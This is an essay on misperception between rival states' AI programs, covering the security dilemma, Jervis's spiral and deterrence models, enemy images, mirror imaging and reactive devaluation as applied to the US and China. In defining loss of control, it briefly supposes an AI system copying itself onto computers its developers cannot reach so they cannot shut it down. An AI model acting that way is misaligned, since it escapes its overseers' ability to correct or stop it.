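# How Rival States Misread Each Other's AI Programs: The Spiral Model, Enemy Images and Mirror Imaging

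## The security dilemma, enemy images and two meanings of mirror imaging

In the study of international politics, misperception means a government's mistaken reading of what another government wants, can do or is about to do. Scholars developed much of the theory during the Cold War with armies, fleets and nuclear missiles in mind, but it also applies to artificial intelligence (AI). The United States and China are watching each other build advanced AI, and officials on both sides have to judge from a distance whether the rival's program threatens them and whether the people who run it are careful. A government that overrates the threat may skip its own precautions to keep up, while one that underrates it may recognize the threat too late.

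### The security dilemma

Suppose two invented countries, A and B, have no wish to attack each other. A's government worries that foreign hackers with AI tools could get into its power grid, so it pays for a large data center where engineers will develop AI models that find weak points in A's software so that A can repair them. B's officials see the site on satellite photographs. They can count the cooling units and estimate the electricity supply, but they can't see what the computers are for, and a model that finds weak points in A's software can probably find them in B's too. So B builds two data centers. A's officials know that their own project was defensive, and they can think of no innocent reason for B to build two. They order three more and put the research under secrecy rules, which B's officials also notice. After a few years, both countries have spent heavily, and each faces a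 better-equipped rival than it did at the start.

This is a security dilemma, in which what one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe. The political scientist John Herz coined the term in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He argued that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it, so each gathers power to escape the power of the rest. That makes the others less secure and "compels them to prepare for the worst" by gathering power too. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, the cycle continues. Herz thought the dilemma was as old as history and the atomic standoff of his own day was only its extreme form. It can arise even when no group is aggressive or mistaken about the others. A's officials could grant that B is probably peaceful and still build, because the power grid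 would be at risk if they were wrong.

The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at the same time, in a lecture printed as *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950) and in a book the following year. He observed that people see only the enemy's sins during a war, but that historians long afterwards often find that each side was half in the right and that a "terrible predicament" had set them at cross-purposes.

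Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, point out a difference between the concept's two pioneers, Herz and Butterfield. Herz argued that fear builds conflict into the structure of relations between groups. Butterfield traced that fear to people's inability to understand how others could mistake their peaceful motives for a threat. A's officials fit Butterfield's description when they puzzle over B's two data centers without asking how their own first one looked to B. An official in Herz's account would understand how it looked to B, but might still build just as much.

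Butterfield's version drew early criticism. A reviewer of the 1951 book, in The Spectator's *Reviews of the Week*, thought he carried "Christian charity almost to excess", arguing that the power of bad men is never negligible. Hans Morgenthau, another founder of the realist school in international relations, had already taken a more pessimistic view in 1946. *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026) interprets Morgenthau as holding that discord lies in the nature of things, so even seeing an adversary's intentions clearly would make little difference.

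Booth and Wheeler define the security dilemma more exactly than Herz does, splitting it into two decisions. B's officials first face a dilemma of interpretation, in which they must decide what A's data center is for. They then face a dilemma of response, in which they must decide whether to deter A or reassure it. Arming out of misplaced suspicion helps to create hostility that nobody wanted, while holding back out of misplaced trust may leave B open to coercion. The British government faced this choice over Germany in the mid-1930s. It could confront German rearmament and perhaps inflame German nationalism, or accept it and risk giving Germany a head start.

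A rival's intentions are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, weapons are ambiguous. A shield looks defensive, but a soldier who also carries a sword can attack from behind it, and Russian and Chinese planners have seen American missile defenses this way. Second, one set of officials can't fully know what another is thinking, which philosophers call the other minds problem. Governments make this worse by keeping secrets and sometimes deceiving each other.

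Booth and Wheeler also complain that many writers confuse the dilemma with one of its possible results. Booth and Wheeler use the term "security paradox" for the result in which two states that seek only their own safety make everybody less safe. In their terms, officials who have concluded that a rival is a definite threat no longer face a dilemma but a "strategic challenge", even if their conclusion is wrong. By the time A orders its three extra data centers, its officials may feel no uncertainty about B. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known account of how states reach that point, the *spiral model*. In this model, states that want only security provoke each other into growing hostility, partly because each assumes that its own peaceful aims are obvious.

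### Enemy images

The spiral runs through what officials believe about each other, and beliefs can drift away from the facts. Boulding (1959), in *National Images and International Systems*, showed where they enter by starting from a mechanical model that he took from Lewis Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematical study of war. Let x be A's hostility toward B, and y be B's hostility toward A. In the simplest version each grows at a rate that depends on the other:

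dx/dt = f(y) and dy/dt = g(x)

Given the starting levels, the two equations determine everything that follows, including whether the pair settles at a steady point. Boulding objected that A's leaders respond to their *image* of y, not to y itself. The first equation should therefore read dx/dt = f(ŷ), where ŷ is the hostility that A's leaders believe they see in B, and the second needs the same change. So if y falls but ŷ does not, A's hostility keeps growing, and B's leaders will soon have real hostility to react to.

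Boulding allowed that a wrong image may correct itself, because it leads people to expect things that do not happen, but he did not expect this to be quick. He argued that national images form mostly in childhood, within the family, and that school history reinforces them. He also thought that leaders in old nations share the popular image more than they impose it. He gave no measurements to support these claims.

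An *enemy image* is a fixed picture of a rival as hostile and untrustworthy, through which people interpret new information about it. *The Belief System and National Images* (Holsti, 1962) quotes Boulding's summary: "the enemy is all bad, one's own nation is of spotless virtue". An enemy image can be accurate about the rival's hostility, as it was for governments that saw Germany as hostile in 1939. The problem is that the image is fixed, so contrary evidence may not change it. For example, if B postpones the release of a new AI model to test it further, an official in A who holds an enemy image of B may decide that B's engineers have run into technical trouble, or that B wants A to relax. The same official would have called B reckless if it had released the model on time.

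### Mirror images and mirror imaging

Two ideas with almost the same name pull in opposite directions here.

Two rivals form a *mirror image* when they hold the same hostile picture of each other. The phrase in this sense comes from the psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who compared Soviet and American opinion around 1960. In an AI version, A's ministers believe that B is racing to build the most powerful system it can, that B's safety rules are for show, and that only their own country is responsible. B's ministers believe the same about A.

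*Mirror imaging* is an analyst's mistaken assumption that a rival thinks and wants as the analyst's own side does. The standard treatment is Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts. Heuer describes analysts filling gaps in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will do what the United States would do in its place. A typical sign is a sentence that begins "if I were running the Indian Government". In 1998, American experts assumed that fear of economic sanctions would keep India's new government from testing nuclear weapons, but India tested them. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set". Heuer's other case dates from 1977, when evidence turned up of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed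 the evidence because they thought South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful.

Heuer picked out these failures with hindsight. They show that the error happens and can be serious, but not how common it is. He also concedes that an analyst with no insight into the other side may have nothing better to go on, and asks only that nobody put much confidence in the result. The CIA still warns its analysts about the habit, which its *Revisiting Sherman Kent's Defense* describes as expecting foreign leaders "to act like us".

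Suppose, for example, that AI companies in A test their models thoroughly because injured customers could sue them. An analyst in A hears that a company in B has released a powerful model and infers that it passed similar tests, since no company in A would skip them. But B's courts do not hear such lawsuits, and the company tested very little. This error reassures the analyst, but the same kind of error can also cause alarm. If A had a secret military AI project, its analysts might assume that B had one too.

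The remedies also conflict. People caught in a mirror image would benefit from noticing how much the rival resembles them, especially in being afraid, but analysts prone to mirror imaging need to stop assuming a resemblance. Advising A's government to "see it from B's side" may fix the first problem but cause the second if A's officials only imagine what they themselves would do in B's position.

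Writers do not always distinguish the terms. Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, used his title phrase for mirror imaging, the Western habit of judging Soviet aims by the standards of a typical Western state, even though "mirror image" is the name of the other idea. When a *Washington Post* correspondent reported that Moscow had acted over Poland out of desperation and self-defense, Baroch replied that a country with the Soviet Union's new missiles and superior conventional forces could hardly be afraid. His paper is advocacy and relies heavily on quotations from critics who agreed with him. It also treats a rival's strength as proof that the rival feels no fear, a flaw Butterfield would have recognized. Baroch's warning against judging a rival by Western standards is still fair, because a government may have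 aims that its observers would never consider.

### What changes when the rival builds AI

A country's *AI program* is its whole effort to build advanced AI, including the private laboratories that design the models, the state bodies that fund, use or regulate them, and the chips and data centers. A foreign official who asks what "B" intends with its program may be lumping together a ministry, an army and a dozen companies with plans of their own.

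A *safety measure* is anything people do to keep an AI system from causing serious harm or escaping control. Developers may test a model for dangerous abilities before release, restrict who can use it, or pause its training, the long computation that produces the model. *Loss of control* means an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. This would happen if, for example, a system copied itself onto computers its developers could not reach, so that they could not shut it down. A criminal who uses an AI system to commit fraud does a different kind of harm, because the system is doing what its user wants.

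Accidents and false alarms occur, but a missile normally stays in its silo until somebody launches it, so a government that studies a rival's missiles mostly wants to know whether the rival would fire them, and at whom. A rival's AI raises the same worry about intent, along with the worry that either side could lose control of a system. B might deliberately use a system against A. B might also have no hostile intent but carelessly lose control of a system, which then does damage across the border. Or A might lose control of its own system, perhaps because it cut testing short to keep pace with B.

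Peaceful aims therefore no longer ensure that a state is safe for its neighbors. A *security seeker* is a state that wants only to be safe, while a *greedy state* would expand even if it were safe. A sloppy security seeker may endanger its neighbors as badly as a careful greedy state, so B's officials have to judge A's competence as well as its intentions. In the circle that Herz described, A's arming hurts A only after B has responded to it, whereas a rushed AI program can hurt A before B has done anything.

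Another, more hopeful difference is that B's safety measures also protect A, so A has a selfish reason to want them to work. But these measures can lead A to slow down only if its officials know about and trust them.

### Three explanations for disbelief

Biased perception is one explanation for why officials in one state might overlook or disbelieve another's safety measures. On this account, the measures are real and evidence for them is available, but officials discount it because they hold an enemy image of the rival and cannot see how threatening they look to the rival. This line of argument runs from Butterfield to the spiral model.

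The rival may also really be dangerous, and then the disbelief is sound judgment. Its government may be greedy or reckless, or may be using talk of safety as cover. People who think so usually accept the *deterrence model*. Under this model, conflict comes from an aggressor who sees concessions as weakness, and the right response is firmness.

Uncertainty may also be enough by itself. Even officials who reason well may have too little evidence to tell a careful program abroad from a careless one, so they prepare for the careless one because a wrong guess could be dangerous. This explanation is close to the views of Herz and the political scientist Barry Posen, whom Booth and Wheeler quote as advising that states "must assume the worst because the worst is possible".

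These explanations differ first on whether the United States and China misread each other. If bias is at work, each side should see the other as more threatening than the facts warrant. If the rival is dangerous, seeing it as a threat should prove accurate, and the worst mistakes should come from people who trusted the rival. If uncertainty alone is the cause, each side should sometimes overestimate the threat and sometimes underestimate it, even where policy stays cautious.

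The accounts also disagree about why safety measures are hard to see from abroad. On the biased-perception account, foreign officials have the evidence but dismiss it. If the rival is dangerous, there may be little safety work to see, or a lot of pretense. On the uncertainty account, foreign officials cannot distinguish real safety work from pretense using the evidence that reaches them.

The way to reduce the mistrust depends on its cause. If the cause is bias, empathy and contact should help. With a dangerous rival, they could be a serious mistake, and the situation calls for firmness and for limits that do not depend on trust. If the cause is uncertainty, the states need better evidence, which can come from inspection or from a *costly signal*, an act that a dangerous state would be less willing to perform than a cautious one.

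## The case that two cautious states can each see the other as reckless

The biased-perception explanation comes mainly from Robert Jervis's spiral model. *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (Jervis, 1976) applies cognitive psychology to how officials interpret other governments and sets out the model in its third chapter.

### How the spiral works

The spiral begins with a sensible precaution, such as state A building a data center to protect its power grid. This makes state B less safe, although neither state has made a mistake yet.

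A's officials mistakenly assume that B can see their peaceful aims. They know why they built the center because they sat in the meetings, and they forget that B's officials did not. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of notes on Jervis's chapter from a 2017 course, splits this assumption into three beliefs. Officials underrate how aggressive their own conduct is. They think that circumstances, above all the other side's behavior, forced them into it. They also assume that the other side knows this.

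Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an argument of this kind in 2024. He wanted the United States to compete hard in AI, partly because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" and would let developers spend time on safety when it mattered most. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the plan depended on Beijing refraining from a preventive war while its rival built *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, and then accepting American safety rules or facing defeat. A Chinese official could reasonably call this a bid for supremacy, and have good reason to fear it, even if the Americans pursuing it were sincere about their peaceful aims.

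When B responds, A's officials believe they have given it no cause for fear, so they conclude that B is hostile. They would have called the same purchase prudent if it were their own, a double standard that psychologists have studied in experiments. Jervis (1988) writes in *War and Misperception* that when another state does something unexpected and unwelcome, officials usually decide that they misjudged its motives, not the situation it faced. Suppose B's leading laboratory skips a month of testing. A's officials may give a *dispositional explanation*, one based on the actor's character or aims, and call the laboratory reckless, when its managers may have been reacting to A's new data centers. Jervis thought that misjudged situations might cause more errors than misjudged motives, but he offered this only as an idea worth exploring.

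Finally, A arms again or finds some way to punish B. According to the MIT notes, A's officials don't reconsider the first measure when it fails, because they think B is in the wrong and knows it. They take B's resistance for a bluff and decide they were too mild. B's officials reason the same way about A. In this way, two states with only minor differences can reach an intense confrontation or even a war.

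With AI, rivalry may also make a state as reckless as its rival believes it to be. Scharre (2021) warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that belief in a race could lead armed forces to cut testing short. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Under schedule pressure, its managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival, so the case shows only that haste can cut testing short even in an organization that wants its aircraft to work. If A's build-out put B's engineers under similar pressure, A's officials would be right that B tests too little but wrong about the reason.

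The MIT notes list two other causes of spirals. One is nationalism. Flattering schoolbooks leave people unaware of the harm their country has done to others, so they see no basis for a foreign grievance. The other is a belief that threatened states usually give in, when they tend to resist. Jervis agreed in 1988 that leading powers often underestimate this resistance. A government that restricts a rival's chip supply, expecting the rival to settle for second place, may instead give it a reason to build its own chip industry.

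States can also spiral without any of these errors, as in Herz's account. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser (1997) calls the security dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model and credits Jervis's 1978 article on offense and defense with showing how states with compatible goals can still end up at war. Another set of MIT OpenCourseWare notes therefore reserves the name "spiral model" for conflicts fueled by misperception and distinguishes them from "tragic" conflicts, which come from security competition.

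### One planner and one target

Two further errors that Jervis described in the 1976 book could speed up the spiral. Officials tend to see another state's behavior as more centralized and coordinated than it is. According to a reader's notes on the book in Yuqi's wiki, this comes from a drive to fit complex and unrelated events into one pattern. Hostile groups overestimate each other's unity, and outsiders think an alliance is more united than its members do. As a result, officials may see a conflict of aims where none exists.

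This error is easy to make about AI programs because private companies do so much of the work. Rendall and colleagues describe American acts that are hard to fit into a single plan. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as the most competent people. The Trump administration has said it wants global AI dominance. But Washington has loosened its chip controls several times and let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A Chinese analyst who was sure there was a master plan would have to fit the chip sales into it, perhaps as a way to keep Chinese laboratories dependent on American chips. Rendall and colleagues conclude more simply that the American government has not consistently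 behaved as if it were in a race.

The same analyst could also misjudge spending. Scharre cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget. Private companies made most AI investments, mostly in areas other than weapons. These figures are old, but an observer who counted every American data center as military would have overestimated the military effort many times over.

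Treating private laboratories as arms of the state is not always a mistake, however. Meserole (2018) observed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma* that commerce drives AI development, even though armies can use the technology too. A model built for programmers may end up in a military command, whatever its makers intended. And if Washington had adopted the commission's proposal, a foreign official who saw the laboratories as part of a state project would have been right. Jervis described a general tendency to overrate central control, but how much control Washington or Beijing has over its companies is a separate question, and the answer may differ between them.

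The error can also make officials less afraid than they should be. If A's officials overestimate how tightly B's government controls its laboratories, they may assume that some ministry would stop a dangerous experiment. If an accident then happens, the same belief makes it look deliberate. Xiao Qian, of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that a government could mistake a malfunctioning system for a coordinated attack. The center is one of the main Chinese sources for the view that the two countries are caught in a security dilemma over AI.

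The other error is that governments misjudge their own place in a rival's thinking. When the rival does something welcome, officials give their own policy too much of the credit. When it does something harmful, they tend to think it meant to harm them, and they overlook whatever they did to provoke it. So if B's largest AI company gives a model away to win customers at home, A's officials may see an attack on A's companies. If B's engineers pause a training run because they worry the model is unsafe, A's officials may wrongly conclude that their chip controls caused the pause, and tighten them.

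### Four acts, each with two readings

The two readings are best documented for export controls on chips. *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Xiao, 2025) reports that Washington restricts technology transfers to China in the name of national security, and that China sees the same measures as meant to contain its AI development, preserve American hegemony and deny it a legitimate right to progress. The table lists export controls alongside three other acts. Readings marked "illustrative" are plausible but do not come from a documented statement.

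| Act | How the doer may justify it | How a rival could read it | Documented statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing build-out | Economic growth, and a lead that leaves time for safety work | A bid for dominance, with military uses to follow | Justification: Aschenbrenner's argument, which Rendall and colleagues quote. Rival's reading: illustrative |
| Export controls on chips | Protection of national security | Containment of the rival's AI development | Both readings: Xiao |
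| Tighter secrecy | Protection against theft and misuse | Concealment of a dangerous ability, or of missing tests | Illustrative |
| Release of open-weight models | Shared benefits, and a chance for outsiders to study the model | A grab for foreign users, or a careless release that nobody can recall | Illustrative |

Both readings of an act can be partly true. Controls that keep chips from a rival's army will also keep them from its hospitals and banks, so a Chinese official who calls the controls containment is accurately describing one of their effects. Some Americans openly say they want this effect. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". A reader in Beijing might take that for government policy, although Zuckerberg speaks for a company that competes with Chinese ones.

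A suspicious official can see bad intent in a rival's secrecy and also in its open-weight releases, which are nearly the opposite. In an open-weight release, a developer publishes the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run the model and alter it. An official who sees bad intent in both learns nothing about the rival from either. There are still real reasons to worry about both, because outsiders can't check tests that a laboratory keeps secret, and a developer can't take back a model once other people have copied it.

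Secrecy meant to prevent theft may also look like evidence of a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that a race is under way partly because they do not see the level of secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. By that standard, laboratories that restricted access to their models to keep criminals out would seem to be joining a race.

Export controls have another drawback, which Meserole pointed out in 2018. Governments can learn what a rival's AI can do from the market, because companies advertise and sell it. Strict controls on both sides would cut off that information and leave each government less certain about the other.

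### Why firmness helps in one case and harms in another

In *To understand international politics, you need to "think about thinking"*, a thread on Jervis's book, Poast (2021) stresses that Jervis did not think the spiral model explained every conflict. Jervis held that both the spiral model and the deterrence model are needed to explain the two world wars.

The two models attribute opposite mistakes to governments. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival expecting it to behave better, but the rival becomes more hostile. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions with the same expectation, but the rival asks for more. The MIT notes add a second mistake to the deterrence model, in which a rival used to concessions may dismiss a later threat that is serious and go too far.

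The years before 1914 are the usual example of a spiral. British officials disagreed about what Germany wanted. Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote a famous memorandum expressing distrust of German aims, and Thomas Sanderson, a retired official, wrote a rebuttal. If Sanderson was right, British firmness gave a nervous country more to fear. But Jervis wrote in 1988 that historians still could not be sure whether British policy rested on a correct view of German aims, so the period may not have been a spiral.

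The 1930s are a clearer case. Jervis judged that the British and French leaders who made concessions to Hitler completely misread him. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Jervis also faulted opponents of the concessions for failing to see that only war would stop Hitler. In 1988 he held that an accurate reading of Hitler would have led London and Paris to go to war far sooner, while they still had the military advantage.

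A threat that might restrain a greedy state can frighten a security seeker into arming, and a concession that would calm a security seeker can encourage a greedy state. Suppose A's officials are considering tighter limits on the chips that B can buy. If B fears domination, it may respond to the limits by spending more on chips and less on testing. If B wants to dominate its neighbors, selling it the chips would help it do so. To choose well, A's officials must know which kind of state B is.

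According to the MIT notes, concessions are riskier when the rival is an aggressor that knows it is one, when its demands are illegitimate, and when it is strong. They are also riskier when the things it asks for are cumulative, meaning that they increase its power to take more. Chips are cumulative because a country can use them to train models that help its engineers design better models. A hotline for reporting AI accidents is not cumulative, so a government that is unsure about its rival could agree to one without much danger and still hesitate over chips.

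Sometimes an aggressor doesn't know that it is one. The notes suggest that Germany under Kaiser Wilhelm II forgot each of its aggressive acts as soon as it had committed it. Such a state sees firmness as unprovoked hostility, so conciliation may be safer even though the state's aims are expansionist. A government that sincerely believed the world would be safer under its own superintelligence might be like this. These conditions come from course notes, not from a test, but they allow for more than a simple choice between trust and force.

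### The argument about the United States and China

Writers were applying the security dilemma to AI well before the current competition over advanced models. Meserole argued in a 2018 article that neither the United States nor China could know how the other would use AI in war or how powerful it would become. This uncertainty could make arming rational for both, so his argument doesn't depend on officials being biased. Scharre's 2021 article is closer to the spiral model because he worried about the effects of a false belief. He thought military competition in AI was not an arms race, but that talk of one could lead governments to field unsafe systems.

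Rendall and colleagues argue that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. Americans have promoted the idea of a race, and China may feel compelled to join one if the idea takes hold. They see three dangers in such a race: the United States could lose it, it could provoke a war, and either country could lose control of its AI. Their concern about war resembles Jervis's account of 1914, in which Germany and Austria attacked largely because they thought events were moving against them. A state that expected its rival to gain a decisive lead in AI might also prefer to act early. Loss of control could occur without any hostile act, because developers in a race have less time to learn how to control their systems.

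The phrase "at least in public" is important to this argument because a country racing in secret might also speak cautiously in public. Even if Rendall and colleagues are right about China, they have described only the start of a spiral, since the two sides would not yet be provoking each other. They are forecasting what China may do if American race talk continues.

They also suspect that some people exaggerate the Chinese threat on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, which gains from policies that favor its growth. A lobbyist who knows that a claim is inflated has not misperceived the threat, so understanding China better would not stop him from making the claim. But an official who believes him does misperceive it, and can start a spiral in good faith.

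Xiao looks at the problem from the Chinese side. The 2025 article applies Herz's account to AI and finds that no authority can bind the two countries, that they suspect each other, and that their protective measures are not making the world safer. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao adds that race talk encourages policymakers to see "even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive or strategic moves". This would make it harder for each country to believe that the other's safety measures are meant for safety. For example, an American rule restricting foreign access to a dangerous model could look like another attempt to hold China back.

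Authors who write about the dilemma can also take a one-sided view of it. The measures Xiao lists as restricting competition in AI are all American, while Chinese industrial policies appear mainly as things that alarmed Washington. Scharre writes that Russia and China are "undoubtedly" less concerned about safety than the United States, but gives no source for the comparison. He also cites a 2019 finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that the Pentagon's testing was "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications". Scharre may still be right about Russia and China, but an author could make the same claim out of trust in his own country's intentions, without knowing much about Russian or Chinese testing.

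### What evidence would count against the spiral model

Timing is one way to test the spiral model. If American acts are driving the Chinese program, it should speed up after them in ways that domestic plans and ordinary commercial growth can't explain. Scharre uses a standard from Michael Wallace, a scholar of arms races, who counted growth in military spending as an arms race only if it was abnormal and came from competition with the other state, not from domestic causes. Normal growth was about 4 to 5 percent a year, and growth in an arms race was above 10 percent. Scharre thought military AI spending did not meet this standard in 2021. If both countries' AI programs would have grown just as fast without a rival, the spiral model would explain little about them.

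A rival's response to restraint would also be informative. If Washington eased its controls and Beijing then relaxed some of its own measures, that would support the spiral model, whereas if Beijing took the concession and pressed for more, that would support the deterrence model. The H200 sales are a poor test because Nvidia also stood to profit and Chinese officials may not have seen them as a concession.

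Internal records could undermine the model in another way. If they showed that American officials had accurately predicted China's fears and gone ahead because they thought waiting was riskier, the policy might still have led to a spiral, but not because the officials assumed their peaceful aims were obvious. Records of a Chinese plan for domination would be more damaging to the model, since they would mean that American suspicion had been justified.

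Jervis warned in 1988 that such evidence is hard to interpret. Officials may say what they want others to think they believe, and a state's intentions may remain unclear even when historians can read all its records. Officials also have to estimate probabilities, so an American official who thinks China is probably aggressive may have made a reasonable estimate even if China turns out not to be. Conversely, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, recognized the danger soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis doubted that he had reasoned better or had more evidence than the colleagues who disagreed with him.

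Scholars also study conflicts more than peaceful relations, so they know little about how accurately friendly governments see each other. Jervis suspected that routine and limits on what states can do contribute more to peace than accurate perception does. If friendly governments misread each other as often as rivals do, proof that Washington and Beijing had misread each other's AI programs would not show that the misreading had made them rivals.

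## How an enemy image makes a rival's caution hard to believe

The spiral model depends on officials failing to recognize a rival's peaceful or cautious acts for what they are. Officials never hear about some of a rival's safety work. The psychology of enemy images deals with the evidence they do see but explain away.

### Dulles and the Soviet troop cuts

In May 1956 the Soviet Union announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, did not take this as a friendly act and said he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

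In *The belief system and national images*, Ole Holsti studied how Dulles dealt with evidence of this kind. He scored each of Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union on how hostile, strong, successful and good or bad it made the country out to be. When Dulles thought Soviet policy had become less hostile, he also tended to think the country was weaker or failing. His general opinion of it hardly changed. Political psychologists call this the inherent bad faith model, in which people ignore an opponent's friendly acts or dismiss them as propaganda or weakness.

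Dulles may have been partly right about the troop cuts, since Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted more workers for the economy and planned to rely more on nuclear weapons. Holsti also had only Dulles's public statements, and Dulles had reason to play down good news in public if he wanted Congress to keep funding the army. Still, it is hard to think of a conciliatory act that Dulles, by his reasoning, would have counted in Moscow's favor.

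An enemy image differs from ordinary suspicion because it leads an official to explain away a rival's caution. Suppose an official in state A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that state B's main laboratory is careful. She also thinks a careful laboratory is three times as likely as a careless one to pause a training run. When the laboratory pauses, her odds that it is careful rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 percent. After a second, unrelated pause, they rise to 9:4, or about 69 percent. Her colleague, who holds an enemy image of B, also starts at 20 percent, but he thinks a careless laboratory would pause just as often, because its models keep breaking or because it wants A to relax. He will still be at 20 percent after ten pauses.

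Her colleague could be right, since a careless laboratory might pause that often. To tell whether he is reasoning or protecting an enemy image, someone would have to ask him what B could do to change his mind.

Even a leader who changes his mind about a rival may not be free to act on his new view. Boulding divided each nation into the powerful few who make decisions and the mass of ordinary people, and argued that the powerful lose power if their image of the world differs too much from the public's. If a president privately believed that a rival's safety measures were real, voters might still punish him for relying on them.

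### The same picture from Moscow

Urie Bronfenbrenner, who gave the mirror image its name, visited the Soviet Union in 1960 and published his account the next year as *The Mirror Image in Soviet-American Relations*. He spoke Russian and started conversations with strangers. They told him the same things about the American government that Americans had been telling him about the Soviet one: it was the aggressor, it deceived its own people, it could not be trusted, and its policy was close to madness.

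He also passed on a story about American schoolchildren who saw a picture of a tree-lined Russian road. When asked why the trees were there, one child thought they stopped people from seeing what was beyond the road, and another thought they were planted to make work for prisoners. The children thought the trees along American roads were there for shade.

Bronfenbrenner's evidence was informal, and Soviet citizens had reason to be careful about what they told a foreigner. The resemblance between the two pictures also doesn't prove that both were false, because one government may deserve a bad opinion more than the other.

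Hostile images also affected what each superpower was willing to offer. The political scientist James Richter writes that both believed accommodation would encourage the other to demand more, and that this belief hampered their negotiations. A government might reason the same way about its own caution in AI. If its officials expect foreigners to read a pause in development as weakness, they have a motive to keep quiet about the pause or not to order one.

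### What else comes with the image

In the 1970s the political scientist Richard Cottam began to classify the images that governments hold of each other, and Richard Herrmann turned the idea into a testable theory. According to *Images in International Relations* (Herrmann, Voss and colleagues, 1997), an image depends on how powerful the other country seems, how its culture compares, and whether it looks like a threat or an opportunity. Combinations of these judgments produce at least four images: enemy, ally, colony and degenerate. The enemy is roughly an equal that threatens one's own side. The degenerate is a strong country whose people have grown soft and whose leaders are confused, so an ambitious neighbor may hope to exploit it.

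Herrmann and his coauthors ran experiments to test whether the parts of each image go together, whether the image affects how people interpret new information, and whether policy choices follow from it. The parts did go together in three of the four images, even among inexperienced analysts. For the enemy image, people's feelings and beliefs together predicted the policies they chose.

If the parts of an enemy image are linked in officials' minds, they can come to believe things about a rival for which they have no separate evidence. An analyst who has good grounds for thinking that B wants to dominate its neighbors may also assume that B's engineers lie about their test results, because the analyst expects an enemy to lie. Herrmann and his colleagues tested this mechanism, but its application to AI is an inference.

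Their result about policy leaves open whether the image causes the choice, since a hawkish person might favor harsh policies and form the image to match. *Images and policy preferences* (1997) reports an experiment that helps address this. The researchers primed participants in a simulated international conflict by exposing them to material that suggested a particular relationship with the opponent. When the material suggested a hostile relationship, participants formed more negative attitudes toward the opponent and chose more confrontational policies. At least in a simulation, then, changing people's image of an opponent affected which policies they chose.

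Some enemy images cover a whole people, not only its government. Johnston (2023), in *Racism and security dilemmas*, argues that security dilemmas have less to do with uncertainty about a rival than with mistaken certainty, and that racial stereotypes are an extreme source of that certainty. He draws on evidence about ideas of racial and ethnic difference in the United States and China. People who think another race is inherently malign will not expect a new safety law to change that. Johnston's argument conflicts with Herz's version of the dilemma, in which officials can arm while still unsure of each other.

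### One act, two countries

In *Attitudes toward U.S. and Russian Actions* (1965), Stuart Oskamp tested American college students for a double standard. He gave them a list of things that both superpowers had done in much the same way. The students judged the acts far more favorably when told the United States had done them.

People can approve of their own side's actions without misperceiving the other side. An American could consistently welcome an American missile base and object to a Soviet one, because only the Soviet missiles were pointed at him. *Value-Guided Attributions* (Sande et al., 1989) is more relevant to disbelief in a rival's caution because it examined perceived motives. Researchers told American students that either the United States or the Soviet Union had carried out an act, and the students explained it. They gave better motives when they thought their own country was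 responsible. But the study only compared the students' opinions with each other. Two governments can do the same thing for different reasons, so the students may have been right about some of the motives.

Proposals allow a tighter test because the text can stay the same. In the 1980s, Constance Stillinger, Lee Ross and their colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States and described a drastic plan for both superpowers to cut their nuclear weapons. They varied only whom they named as the plan's author.

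| Supposed author of the plan | Share who thought it favorable to the United States or even-handed |
|---|---|
| President Ronald Reagan | 90 percent |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80 percent |
| Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader | 44 percent |

Ross and Stillinger called this *reactive devaluation*, meaning that a proposal loses appeal because an opponent makes it. Attributing the proposal to Reagan instead of the analysts raised its score by 10 points, while attributing it to Gorbachev lowered it by 36, so distrust of the rival mattered more here than loyalty to the president. The effect also appears outside the United States and the Cold War. In a later experiment, Israeli Jews thought less of an Israeli peace plan when they believed that Palestinians had written it.

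Some of this caution is sensible. Gorbachev was unlikely to propose a treaty that was bad for the Soviet Union, and a pedestrian who knew little about warheads could reasonably suspect a catch. That inference is strongest when whatever helps one side hurts the other, as with a disputed piece of land, and much weaker for measures that keep AI systems under control, because B's neighbors benefit from those too.

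### Feeling strong and feeling threatened

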